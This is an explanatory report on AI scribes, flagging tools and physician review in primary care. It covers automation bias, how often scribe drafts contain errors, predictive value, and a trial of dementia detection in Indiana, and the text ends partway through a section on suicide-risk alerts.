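# Keeping physicians in the loop: human judgement and automation in AI-assisted primary care

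## What AI tools do in primary care and where the physician stands

Primary care is a patient's first and continuing point of contact with medicine, usually through a family doctor, general practitioner (GP) or clinic. Artificial intelligence (AI) software now does some of its routine work. It drafts notes and letters, identifies patients who may need attention, and suggests diagnoses and treatments. The usual safeguard is a physician in the loop, who can examine and change what an AI system proposes, before or after it takes effect. How much this protects a patient depends on what the tool does, when the physician reviews its output, and what information the physician has.

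### How primary care differs from a specialty

According to *"Medically unexplained" symptoms and symptom disorders in primary care*, clinicians often see people before a condition or a pattern of symptoms has fully developed, which makes physical disease hard to rule out. *Multiple perspectives on symptom interpretation in primary care research* reports that most patients present with symptoms but no identifiable disease. The GP therefore has to keep both possibilities open from the first meeting, without sending everyone for tests that carry risks of their own.

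Chest pain is a good example. *Coronary heart disease in primary care*, the protocol for a review of how well doctors diagnose the disease, reports that 12.8 to 14.6% of primary care patients with chest pain have it. For most of the others, the pain comes from the muscles, gullet or lungs, has a psychological cause, or is never explained. The electrocardiogram and the blood test for heart damage both lack sensitivity in the early stages of a heart attack. Hospital experience also transfers badly to general practice. *Causes of chest pain in primary care*, a systematic review, confirmed that the mix of diagnoses there differs greatly from that in emergency departments.

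When fewer patients have a disease, a diagnostic program's alarms become less reliable and its all-clears more reliable. Suppose a program correctly classifies 90% of chest-pain patients who have heart disease and 90% of those who don't. Of 1,000 chest-pain patients in general practice, about 140 have heart disease. The program flags 126 of them, along with 86 of the 860 who don't have it, so about four in ten alarms are false. In a cardiology clinic where half the patients have the disease, one in ten would be false. In general practice the program also clears 788 people, 14 of whom have the disease. A GP who trusted every all-clear would miss those 14, but would be right 98% of the time and so have little reason to stop trusting the program.

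Primary care visits commonly last ten to twenty minutes, and physicians have a lot of work to do outside them. The Commonwealth Fund, an American health-policy foundation, cites an estimate that US primary care physicians would need nearly 27 hours a day to complete all recommended care and administration, including three hours for documentation. Nobody attempts all of this, but the estimate helps explain the demand for anything that saves time. In Britain, *AI and smarter systems help doctors reclaim time for patients*, published by the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors, reports that 60% of GPs find it difficult at least once a week to provide the care they would like to, compared with 41% of all doctors.

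Family doctors have the advantage of knowing their patients. When they assess chest pain, they draw on what they have learned about the patient over the years as well as on the examination. This advantage is more limited than tradition suggests, at least in the United States, where 43% of adults report a relationship of five years or more, according to Commonwealth Fund figures in Becker's Hospital Review's *Primary care in the US*.

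*AI and the Future Primary Care Workforce* (2025), an issue brief from the California Health Care Foundation (CHCF), predicts that AI will spread faster in fields where patients' problems are more uniform and predictable, such as radiology. AI results are also easier for a human to check in radiology than in primary care. A radiologist who doubts the software can look again at the same scan, but a GP who doubts a draft prescription may need a fact that isn't in the record, for instance that the patient stops taking her tablets whenever she feels well.

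Tests of medical AI mostly leave out these features. *Misaligned by design*, a 2026 paper on generative AI in Nordic and European primary care, examines HealthBench, a prominent benchmark of 5,000 conversations scored against criteria written by 262 physicians. Each conversation stands alone, so the benchmark cannot measure how a model handles the same patient over repeated visits, and it does not reproduce the low-prevalence mix of complaints that a GP sees. The paper also cites a review of 519 studies of language models in health care, of which only 5% used data from real patient care and barely 1% measured whether a model's confidence matched how often it was right. GPs therefore usually have little evidence about how often a tool errs with patients like theirs.

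### The kinds of tool

An AI scribe records a consultation and drafts the clinical note. A message drafter writes a reply to a question a patient has sent through the clinic's online portal, for a clinician to edit and send. A flag is a signal from software that a patient may need attention, such as a risk score that moves someone up a call list.

Decision support advises clinicians on diagnosis or treatment but leaves the decision to them. It may be a search tool that the physician queries, or a program that runs in the background and comments on what the physician has entered. In AI history-taking, a chatbot interviews the patient before the physician steps in and passes on a summary, sometimes with a proposed plan. Autonomous renewal leaves the most to the software, which itself reissues a prescription for a drug the patient already takes. This is now on trial in Utah.

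In practice the categories overlap. Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues (2026), in *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*, surveyed 598 GPs. Of the 216 current scribe users who described what they used it for, 9% mentioned help with clinical decisions, such as interpreting symptoms or suggesting possible diagnoses, and 4% mentioned help with prescribing. A practice that adopts a scribe to write notes can end up getting clinical advice from it without anyone having planned how to check that advice.

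### How many clinicians use them

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) questioned 1,692 US physicians in all specialties in January and February 2026. It found that 72% had brought at least one AI tool into their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. A higher figure, 81%, is more widely cited. Fierce Healthcare's *AMA: Physicians' use of AI doubled from 2023 to 2026* gave it as the share of physicians who currently use AI, but it includes another 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered.

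| Use in practice | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans, progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, charts, visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Chart summaries | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to portal messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Assistive diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

Two later surveys found higher daily use, though both come from companies with a commercial interest. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a November survey by Doximity in which more than half of US physicians said they used AI every day. *Elation Health Fall 2026 Primary Care AI Survey* (Pennic, 2026) puts daily use in primary care at 75%, based on a poll by a maker of patient-record software.

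Usage logs are stronger evidence than either. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* summarises a *JAMA* study of OpenEvidence, an AI platform that answers clinical questions. The number of physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners using it each month rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Of the queries, 51.9% concerned clinical decisions, often in areas outside the user's own specialty.

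British estimates of GPs' AI use vary widely. In summer 2025, the Nuffield Trust's *AI: how can general practice make the best use of it?* found that 28% of 2,108 GPs used some form of AI in clinical practice. That August, *Ambient AI in primary care* put the use of scribes alone at 14% of 1,003 GPs. In May 2026, Derksen and colleagues reported that 40% of the GPs they surveyed used scribes, on average in 60% of their consultations. Some of the difference must be growth. Their respondents were younger and more often male than GPs in England as a whole, but this does not explain the gap, because weighting raised the estimate slightly, to 43%. A survey about AI scribes may also attract people who use them.

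In the same survey, 63% of current users had picked their scribe on a colleague's recommendation, and 26% had one that the practice had commissioned. When scribes are adopted this way, the individual doctor often decides, perhaps without thinking about it, how closely anyone checks the output.

### Three positions for the physician

Suppose a 74-year-old woman takes 10 milligrams of lisinopril a day for high blood pressure. Her home readings have crept up, and an AI system proposes doubling the dose. The proposal is sensible based on the readings alone, but last month, during a visit about her knee, she mentioned that she gets dizzy when she stands and had fallen in the kitchen. A higher dose could make another fall more likely, so a careful physician would first measure her blood pressure while she is standing.

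Review before action means that a clinician approves each AI output before it reaches the patient, the record or the pharmacy. The physician opens the queued order, remembers the fall or finds it in last month's note, and asks the patient to come in instead of sending the order to the pharmacy. The drawback is that every order waits for a physician, including the great majority that need no change.

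Under review after action, a clinician checks all of the AI's decisions, or a sample of them, after they have taken effect. The patient starts the higher dose that evening. A physician who reads the order on Friday can still reduce the dose, but the patient has already spent several days at greater risk. Sampling weakens the protection further. If ten of 1,000 orders are wrong and a physician reads a random fifty, there is about a 60% chance that none of the wrong orders are among them. Over months, a sample can reveal that the software makes a certain kind of mistake, but it will probably miss the mistake in this patient's order.

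Under escalation only, the AI acts alone and calls a clinician only when its rules require it, such as when the patient's potassium is too high or her systolic pressure exceeds 180. If no rule covers falls, or if the fall is recorded only in free text that the system does not process, the order goes through without a physician seeing it. This keeps physicians out of the cases the designers did not foresee, where they would be most useful.

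A single tool can put the physician in two of these positions at once. When software flags patients for a phone call, a nurse or doctor can review each flagged patient before acting. But they learn nothing about the patients the software left off the list, so for those patients the arrangement amounts to escalation only.

### When the physician's check adds nothing

Over-reliance means accepting AI output that the clinician should have rejected or corrected, such as the double dose for the woman who fell. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring correct output. If the woman had not fallen, a physician who rejected the proposal out of general distrust would have left her high blood pressure untreated until the next visit. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence. It is a main cause of over-reliance, though haste or a missing fact can also lead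 a clinician to approve a wrong proposal. Deskilling means losing an ability by leaving the work to a machine. A physician who has let software set every dose for years may no longer notice when one looks wrong. In the American Medical Association's survey, 88% of physicians were at least mildly concerned about loss of skill, though this figure does not show how many had lost any.

In a realistic queue, the same order is one of sixty proposals waiting at six in the evening. The screen shows the drug, the old and new doses, the last few readings and an "approve" button. The physician spends ten seconds on the order, finds that the dose fits the readings, and approves it. By any formal standard this was review before action, and the record carries a signature, whatever its legal weight, but the patient gets exactly the treatment she would have got without a physician.

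A little algebra shows how easily this happens. Let *e* be the share of AI outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the physician catches and corrects, and *f* the share of right outputs that the physician changes for the worse. The error rate after review is then

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

A physician who approves everything has *c* = 0 and *f* = 0, and the error rate stays at *e*. A conscientious physician may barely improve on that. If the software errs in 2% of cases, and the physician catches half of those errors but spoils 1% of the right outputs, the final error rate is 1.98%. If the software errs in 10% of cases, the same physician reduces the rate to 5.9%. The formula treats all errors as equally harmful, so it understates the benefit of a physician who catches the dangerous half. Still, as the software improves, a physician can spoil fewer right outputs before review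 adds more errors than it removes.

An approval rate therefore reveals very little about how well a physician reviews the software's proposals. A physician who accepts 98% of them may be judging well or not paying attention, and the difference shows only in cases where the software was wrong.

### Four conditions for a real check

To check the software's output rather than just sign off on it, the physician needs enough information to judge it. In the example, this means seeing the note about the fall as well as the blood-pressure readings. If the screen shows only the data the software used, the physician can confirm that the proposal follows from those data but cannot see what they left out.

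The physician also needs time to check orders. Spending ten seconds on each of sixty orders takes ten minutes, but opening the last visit note for each, at two minutes a patient, takes two hours. If a clinic fills the time saved by software with more patients, the physician has to fit the checking into a day that was already too long.

Another factor is skill, the ability to recognise a wrong answer without help. The OpenEvidence figures are a little concerning here, because clinicians are least able to spot a bad answer when they ask about a field outside their own. A GP would ordinarily have the skill to adjust a blood-pressure drug, provided they still do it often enough.

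Last, the physician must have the power to change the outcome. A physician who reviews a prescription on Friday cannot undo the effect of tablets the patient swallowed on Tuesday. Even a physician who reviews a decision before it takes effect may lack this power, if approving it takes one click but refusing it takes a written justification and a call from a manager.

If any one of these is missing, the check is ineffective. Even with all four, it can fail, because automation bias can also affect a skilled physician who has the whole record open and plenty of time. CHCF's brief warns in general terms that clinicians may assume the AI is working properly and miss a problem that then does widespread harm.

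## AI scribes that draft the clinical note

In the lisinopril example, the physician could learn about the patient's fall because last month's note mentioned it. If an AI scribe drafts that note, it may leave out a passing remark about a fall, and the physician may not notice the omission. Scribes work under review before action, since a draft joins the record only when the physician signs it.

### From conversation to signature

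The physician starts the scribe on a phone or computer, and it records the visit. The recording can cause errors if it picks up other people. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues, 2025) tested six products on four simulated primary care consultations and found that side conversations and extra speakers affected the accuracy of both transcripts and notes. In a small orthopaedic study, *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care*, 6 of 68 drafts contained critical inaccuracies. In five of the six, background words or fragments of conversation had ended up in key parts of the note.

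Speech recognition then turns the audio into a transcript and assigns each remark to a speaker. Accents, poor sound and uncommon drug names produce wrong words, and a wrong speaker label can attribute one person's history to another. For *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, in January and February 2026. Some had seen drafts that recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's, or that included another patient's chemotherapy order because a nurse had come in to discuss it. The patient watchdog Healthwatch England found that scribes were getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in National Health Service records, according to *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026).

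Next, a language model writes a note from the transcript, commonly under four headings: what the patient reported, what the examination found, the physician's assessment, and the plan. Because the model has to select and condense, it can make errors even when the transcript is accurate. One of the Irvine clinicians complained of saying "possibly" and finding a definite diagnosis in the draft. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) describe a clinician who proposed a thumb splint and immediately changed it to a wrist brace, but the note recorded that the splint had been applied. Two of the three products they tested also recorded examination findings for telephone consultations, in which nobody had examined the patient.

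The quality of the transcript does not reliably predict the quality of the note. Ha and colleagues found that some excellent notes came from slightly flawed transcripts, and the reverse. Five of the six products they studied delivered a draft about a minute after a 15-minute consultation ended.

The physician now corrects the draft, adds to it, shortens it and signs it. The physician can miss an error in the draft or introduce a new one by editing in a hurry. Once the note is signed, other clinicians and any software that later reads the record treat it as an account of what happened. If it describes a normal examination that never took place, it becomes evidence that someone examined the patient and found nothing wrong.

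### What a microphone misses

When a patient points to her right knee and says "it hurts here", the physician can see which knee she means, but the recording captures only her words. The recording also leaves out a limp, a rash or the label on a box of tablets.

Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, measured how much information an AI scribe loses without video when documenting a medication history. Ten pharmacists wore camera glasses and recorded simulated interviews with the medicine packets in view. The researchers ran 100 of these recordings through the same AI model twice, once with the video and once with the sound alone. Accuracy was 98% with video and 81% without, and omissions rose from 10 to 358. With sound alone, the model got the strength and form of the medicine right only 28% of the time. The comparison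 somewhat favours video, because the team had tuned its instructions to the model on video recordings and every simulated patient had the packets to hand. However, tuning the instructions for sound alone would not let the model recover a tablet strength that nobody read out.

Other parts of a note come from information that was never spoken during the visit. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) compared therapists' notes with transcripts and identified the statements that the transcript did not support. The therapist had drawn these from watching and handling the patient, measurements, the chart or clinical judgement.

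Clinicians have started to compensate by talking more. Those interviewed by Guo and colleagues said things such as "it looks like there's a rash on your right arm" when a patient pointed, or named each step of an examination as they did it. Some summarized the whole visit aloud at the end. This gives the scribe more information for the note, but if physicians switch to technical terms to improve the note, patients may understand less of the consultation.

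### How much time scribes save

In the first of two randomised trials, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to one of two scribes or to their usual way of working. The trial ran from November 2024 to January 2025. Physicians with Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing notes than the control group (plausible range 1.8 to 17.2% less). Those with Microsoft's DAX Copilot spent 1.7% less (9.4% less to 5.9% more), a difference that chance could easily explain. The two ranges overlap widely, so the trial does not show that Nabla is the better product. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits, which must have reduced any effect.

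A University of Wisconsin trial gave AI scribes to 66 practitioners at different, randomly chosen times over 24 weeks, so that researchers could compare the practitioners with one another. According to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*, practitioners spent about 22 fewer minutes a day on notes when they had the scribes. Work outside working hours appeared to fall by half an hour a day, but that result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers removed the most extreme 3% of daily observations.

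The largest of these studies, published in *JAMA* in 2026, followed 8,581 clinicians at five US academic health systems, 1,809 of whom used scribes. MDLinx's *AI scribes hit the 'modest savings' chapter* (2026) reports a saving of about 16 minutes of documentation per eight-hour shift. *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, a release from Mass General Brigham, which co-led the study, gives the saving as 10% of documentation time. Primary care physicians gained more than most, as did the 32% of users who used a scribe in over half their visits, whose documentation time fell three times as much. The study was not randomised, so the clinicians with most to gain may have used the tool more. Time in the record outside working hours did not differ significantly between users and non-users.

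A pilot in Hawaii suggests why physicians like AI scribes so much even though the scribes save little time. Harvey, Morita and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, followed 79 clinicians from December 2024 to February 2025. The number who said they spent eight or more hours a week on records outside clinic fell from 25 to 6. But when the team analysed software logs for frequent users, they found that evening and weekend work had fallen by less than four minutes a day, a change that could have been due to chance. Ratings of how mentally demanding it was to write notes nearly halved, so the physicians may have been reporting that the work took less effort more than that it took less time.

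Both randomised trials also found less exhaustion. In the Wisconsin trial, where exhaustion was one of the main outcomes, the score for exhaustion and detachment from colleagues and patients fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale. In the UCLA trial, burnout and workload scores improved with both products, including the one that saved no measurable time, but these were secondary results that the researchers said needed confirmation in larger trials. Participants in both trials knew when they had a scribe. The Hawaiian pilot found no significant change in burnout.

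### How often the drafts are wrong

Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, studied drafts from real visits at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. Thirty-one physicians who had volunteered to try a scribe, three-quarters of them in family or internal medicine, rated 356 of their own drafts. In 18% of the drafts, the scribe had left out something the physician would have included. Invented information appeared in 11.5%, and 9.3% contained something from the conversation that was wrong or in the wrong place.

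Most of these errors were minor, but 19 drafts, or 5.3%, contained an error that the physician thought could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. Another incorrectly listed the patient as having diabetes, and a third left out a discussion of weight loss and fatigue. The physicians judged by their own standards and could count only the errors they noticed, so the true rate may well be higher.

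Those drafts are now more than two years old. Fox and colleagues captured most of theirs in August 2026 and the rest in June. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. An AI model searched each note for possible errors. Two AI reviewers were then told to reject any finding they reasonably could, and a third settled disagreements. At least one error survived this review in 31.3% of the notes. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 sampled findings, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample.

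Some of the errors could have changed treatment. One note recorded a full dose of paracetamol as half a dose. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and the draft recorded an aspirin allergy. A clinician relying on that note might withhold aspirin from a patient having a heart attack.

The error rates of 5.3% and 31.3%, reported two years apart, measure different things, so they don't show that scribes got worse. The Davis figure counts only potentially serious errors, whereas the newer one covers any error that passed the reviewers' test. The products in the newer study also had no patient record to draw on. Excluding the invented names, sexes and dates that a linked record might have prevented, the rate was 24.8%. The reviewers' instructions matter even more. When Fox and colleagues re-examined a fifth of the notes, 28% had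 an error under the strict instructions and 97% under instructions to flag whatever a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before signing. The two studies are directly comparable only on the share of notes with an omission, which was 18% at Davis and 15.4% in the newer test, giving little sign that omissions have disappeared.

Error rates for AI scribes should also be compared with those of human note-takers. In a study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers wrote notes from recordings of five simulated primary care visits, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that the human notes scored higher in all five cases. The gap was widest for a patient with acute low back pain, with scores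 of 43.8 out of 50 for humans and 20.3 for AI, according to The Hospitalist. The recordings were difficult to work from. According to NEJM Clinician, two included accented speech, one had background noise, and in another both people wore masks.

A smaller comparison had the opposite result. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* scored 18 pairs of notes from real outpatient appointments, with one note in each pair written by the clinician and the other by the scribe. The AI notes averaged 37.1 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6. The scribe's notes were more thorough and better organised, while the clinicians' were slightly more accurate. The studies' results may differ mostly because of how the human notes were written. People writing a note from a recording for a test can concentrate on it, whereas a clinician in a working clinic has the next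 patient waiting. It would be unfair to hold scribes to a standard that ordinary notes don't meet, although 18 pairs are too few to be conclusive.

### Why omissions are the hardest errors to catch

A physician who reads "start aspirin" in a draft can recognise it as wrong, but a fall that the draft leaves out gives them nothing on the screen to recognise. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* points out that the clinician has to reconstruct the visit from memory to notice the omission, which brings back part of the work the scribe was meant to remove. Memory is also weakest at the end of a full clinic, when many physicians catch up on notes.

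Omissions are common, too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion to the three-product test, cites three audits by human reviewers in which omissions made up 54 to 86% of all errors. The paper tests whether a second AI model can check the scribe's work. The models reliably recognised notes with added or altered content, but did little better than chance on notes with omissions. A method that first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note did better, though Fox and colleagues report that it still caught only about a quarter of the notes with an omission. Links from each sentence of a note to the transcript, a design feature discussed later, have a similar limit, because omitted content has no sentence in the note to link from.

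### How many serious errors get through

Suppose a physician sees 20 patients a day and a scribe drafts every note. If 5.3% of drafts contain a potentially serious error, as at Davis, the expected number per day is

20 × 0.053 = 1.06,

or about one. If the physician's review misses one in ten of these, then

1.06 × 0.1 = 0.106

get through each day, which is one every nine or ten working days, or roughly every two working weeks. In a practice with five such physicians, it would be one every two days.

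The calculation assumes that the Davis rate applies to this physician's patients and product, and that each faulty draft has one serious error. Because the sample had only 19 faulty drafts, the true rate could plausibly be from 3.4 to 8.2%, or 0.7 to 1.6 faulty drafts a day. Physicians who use a scribe in only a third of visits, as in the UCLA trial, would sign a serious error about once every six weeks. An error is "serious" if it could cause harm if left in the record. Many such errors would harm nobody, because the patient knows her own dose or the next clinician asks again.

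The one-in-ten miss rate is the weakest assumption because it is only illustrative. The Davis physicians rated drafts before they were corrected, and the study did not track which errors remained in the signed notes. Fox and colleagues also counted errors in the drafts and did not test how many a clinician would catch before signing. If physicians missed half the serious errors, one would get through every other day. Experiments that gave doctors wrong drafts, discussed later, suggest how high the miss rate can go.

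The need to save time limits how carefully physicians can check drafts. The 16 minutes saved in the *JAMA* study, spread over 20 notes, come to 48 seconds a note, after whatever review the physicians already did. If they spent another minute checking each draft, they would be slower than colleagues without a scribe. A clinic that adopts scribes to save time therefore has a reason not to ask for more careful reading.

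### Why the share of words edited says little

Health systems want to know whether physicians read the drafts, and the easiest thing to measure is how much physicians edit them. At Davis, the vendor counted the words that physicians had added, replaced or deleted and divided the total by the length of the final note. The median was 9%, and 143 of 960 notes (14.9%) had no edits. Physicians may have checked some of these 143 notes and found nothing to change.

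Physicians probably signed some unedited drafts without reading them carefully, but many others may have needed no correction. Physicians had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated. The share of notes they left unedited was far lower. The two figures come from different samples, but the gap suggests that physicians made many changes to drafts that contained no errors.

In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (2026), Guo, Hu and colleagues sorted 713 edits by content, from 200 notes written between September 2024 and August 2025. Forty percent of the edits involved tests, procedures and orders, 30% symptoms, 27% medication and 26% diagnoses, with some edits counted in more than one category. One physician changed "Keppra one pump" to "Keppra 500 mg", correcting a nonsensical dose of an epilepsy drug. Another changed "epilepsy" to "refractory focal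 epilepsy", making a true statement more precise. By word count, the second edit is at least as large as the first.

Clinicians make other changes for billing, legal caution or taste. They told the Irvine interviewers that they added detail to justify a charge, shortened wordy paragraphs, and wrote "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus" in case they were wrong. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that when clinicians replaced text, they added words of uncertainty more often than they removed them. Cutting a repetitive paragraph may change 20% of a 400-word note without affecting anyone's care, while adding "likely" before a diagnosis changes only one word, or 0.25%, and may keep the next doctor from treating a guess as settled.

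Physicians' personal styles add more noise to measures of editing. At Davis, the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) describes a small group of heavy editors who probably restructured entire drafts. Even a physician who rewrites every sentence in her preferred style may not remember the fall.

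In the earlier formula, *c* is the proportion of errors that the physician catches, and *f* is the proportion of correct drafts that the physician makes worse. The share of words edited measures neither, because measuring them requires an independent account of what happened in the visit. Edit counts are more useful for following one physician over time, as Taylor and colleagues propose. If a physician who used to change 15% of each draft now changes 1%, the reason is worth investigating, although the product may simply have improved.

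### Whether writing the note is part of the thinking

Some physicians value writing the note because it makes them reason. *Does using AI change how doctors think?*, in The Medical Republic, traces the four-part note to Lawrence Weed, a physician who wanted his colleagues to show their reasoning on the page. In *The Optimized Doctor*, Benabio, chief of dermatology at Kaiser Permanente in San Diego, welcomes scribes but thinks they take away the work of synthesis. Benabio considers that work the critical part of Weed's discovery that writing notes organised around the patient's problems helped doctors think better.

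To write an assessment, a physician has to decide which problems matter, commit to an explanation and fit the findings to it. Findings that don't fit make the assessment harder to write. A physician who types "fell in kitchen, dizzy on standing" a few lines above "lisinopril 10 mg" has a chance to connect the fall to the drug. A physician reading a fluent draft only has to find the explanation already in it acceptable. If this is right, a scribe could weaken a physician's judgement even when every word of its draft is accurate.

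The argument is stronger for some parts of the note than for others. A lot of clinical writing involves little thought. Fox and colleagues cite research that found 54 to 78% duplication between successive notes in hospital records, and one Irvine oncologist described listing every detail of a consent discussion "just to be able to bill". A physician loses nothing intellectually by handing such text to software, but the reasoning happens in the assessment and plan.

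Defenders of scribes reply that the more important thinking takes place during the consultation, and that physicians do it better when they aren't typing. KFF Health News' *Doctors Increasingly See AI Scribes in a Positive Light. But Hiccups Persist* describes a patient in Pennsylvania who had her doctor's full attention for a 30-minute check-up and saw the AI summary at the end. A physician who is watching may notice a patient grip the desk as she stands up. Showing patients the summary also lets them point out omissions, such as a fall they mentioned.

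Evidence for the reply comes mainly from physicians. In Hawaii, they rated their ability to give patients undivided attention at 4.1 out of 5, up from 3.5, but their patients reported no clear change. Among patients of frequent scribe users, the share who said the clinician had definitely listened carefully went from 92.6% to 93.2%, which could be chance. Scores that high leave little room for improvement, so a real benefit might not have shown up.

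Voigt (2026), in an essay for the medical magazine *The Pharos*, doubts that removing paperwork will be enough to restore physicians' attention to patients. Voigt attributes the loss of attention to pressure to see more patients in less time, and expects that pressure to continue in another form. The *JAMA* study gives this concern limited support so far. Scribe users saw about half a patient more per week, which would take up only a small part of the time they saved. Clinics could still raise their targets once they come to rely on the time saved.

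None of the trials tested whether physicians with scribes made better or worse diagnoses, so the disagreement remains unresolved. Clinicians in Hawaii reported less mental effort, which is consistent with both views, since they may have given up only clerical work or some of the reasoning as well. Experienced physicians can presumably still reason through a case without writing the note, but trainees who learn with scribes may never acquire the habit of reasoning this way. This concern is discussed further under loss of skill.

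Physicians can use an AI scribe for only part of the note. At Irvine, they could accept the scribe's draft of the history and write the assessment and plan themselves. Those who summed up each problem aloud before the patient left also did much of the synthesis that Benabio fears losing, and the patient could correct them.

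## Tools that flag patients who need extra attention

Flagging software looks for patients who need help that nobody has thought to offer them. For example, a woman with early dementia may come in for blood-pressure checks for two years before a relative or doctor mentions her memory. Much of this software works from the medical record, so it can lack details that a scribe left out.

### How a flag is made

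In *Digital Detection of Dementia in Primary Care*, Boustani, Ben Miled and colleagues (2025) tested a typical flag in Indianapolis. When an older patient registered at the clinic, an algorithm calculated a dementia risk score from the data already in her record. If the score was above 59%, the clinician received an inbox message that showed which features of the record had raised the score and recommended referral to a specialist centre.

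Other tools have the same four parts: data, a score, a threshold and a message. The data may be heart sounds or a recorded conversation, and the message may be a pop-up window or a name on a nurse's call list. The score only estimates risk from patterns in earlier patients' data. Somebody chooses the threshold above which the clinic should act, and the tool flags patients whose scores exceed it.

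### What a flag is worth

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the tool does not flag. A physician looking at a flag needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who have the condition. As in the chest-pain example, this value is lower when fewer patients have the condition.

Take 1,000 older patients, 30 of whom have undiagnosed dementia, and a tool with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It flags

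30 × 0.80 = 24

people who have dementia and

970 × 0.10 = 97

who don't. That makes 121 flags, with a positive predictive value of 24 ÷ 121, or about 20%. Four in five flagged patients do not have dementia, and the tool misses six who do.

Lowering the threshold catches more of the 30 but flags more healthy people. The table shows how this might affect a clinic that spends half an hour assessing each flagged patient. The middle row is the example above, and the other two use invented but realistic figures.

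| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged | Found | Missed | Predictive value | Hours of assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 97% | 47 | 18 | 12 | 38% | 24 |
| Middle | 80% | 90% | 121 | 24 | 6 | 20% | 61 |
| Low | 90% | 80% | 221 | 27 | 3 | 12% | 111 |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one adds 100 assessments and finds three more people with dementia. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much an early diagnosis helps them and what else the clinic could do with the 50 hours. A clinic with time for only 50 assessments would do better with the high threshold, because it could assess all 47 flagged patients and find 18 with dementia, whereas 50 patients picked at random from the middle list would include about ten.

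Predictive value falls much further for rarer events. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, a systematic review, includes a model tested on 120,398 American hospital patients, 0.4% of whom harmed themselves within 180 days. The model's specificity was 95%, but only 4.8% of the patients it flagged harmed themselves, and it missed 41% of all the patients who did.

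### The dementia trial in Indiana

The Indianapolis trial included 5,325 patients aged 65 or over at nine clinics in low-income neighbourhoods. None had a diagnosis of dementia or mild cognitive impairment. Three clinics continued as usual, three used the algorithm alone, and three combined it with a ten-question survey about memory and daily life, which patients could complete through the clinic's online portal. The researchers counted new diagnoses of dementia or mild cognitive impairment over 12 months.

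Clinics providing usual care diagnosed 12.4% of patients, compared with 10.3% in clinics using the algorithm alone and 15.4% in those using both tools. After adjustment for patients' characteristics, the odds of a diagnosis were 31% higher with both tools than with usual care (plausible range 5 to 64% higher). The algorithm alone had no significant effect, although it had 76% sensitivity and 80% specificity in earlier testing.

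The combination's success is hard to explain because only 20.7% of patients in those clinics completed the survey. The paper's counts imply that 65 of the 476 who completed it received a diagnosis (13.7%), compared with 290 of the 1,825 who did not (15.9%). Patients' answers therefore can't directly account for most of the extra diagnoses. Boustani and colleagues suggest that the survey made clinicians trust the algorithm more, which would also have affected patients who never completed the survey. Chance differences between clinics could also explain the result, since each group had only three clinics. The researchers estimated that clinics accounted for less than 1% of the variation in diagnoses, but this estimate is based on only nine clinics. Because no clinic used the survey alone, the study can't rule out that the survey would have worked as well without the algorithm.

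According to the paper, the combined approach took no additional time from the clinical team. This may be true of collecting the data, but 36.7% of patients in those clinics had tests or scans that could form part of a dementia assessment, compared with 29.0% under usual care, and someone had to order and interpret them. The trial also did not measure whether being diagnosed made patients better off. The US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening, has found too little evidence to recommend for or against screening older people for cognitive impairment.

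### Pop-ups, silent alerts and alert fatigue

A warning can fail even when the risk score behind it is right. Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, tested two ways of showing clinicians the same warning at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. When a patient checked in, software used diagnoses, medicines, past visits and demographic data to estimate the risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days. A 2% threshold flagged 596 of 7,732 visits (8%).

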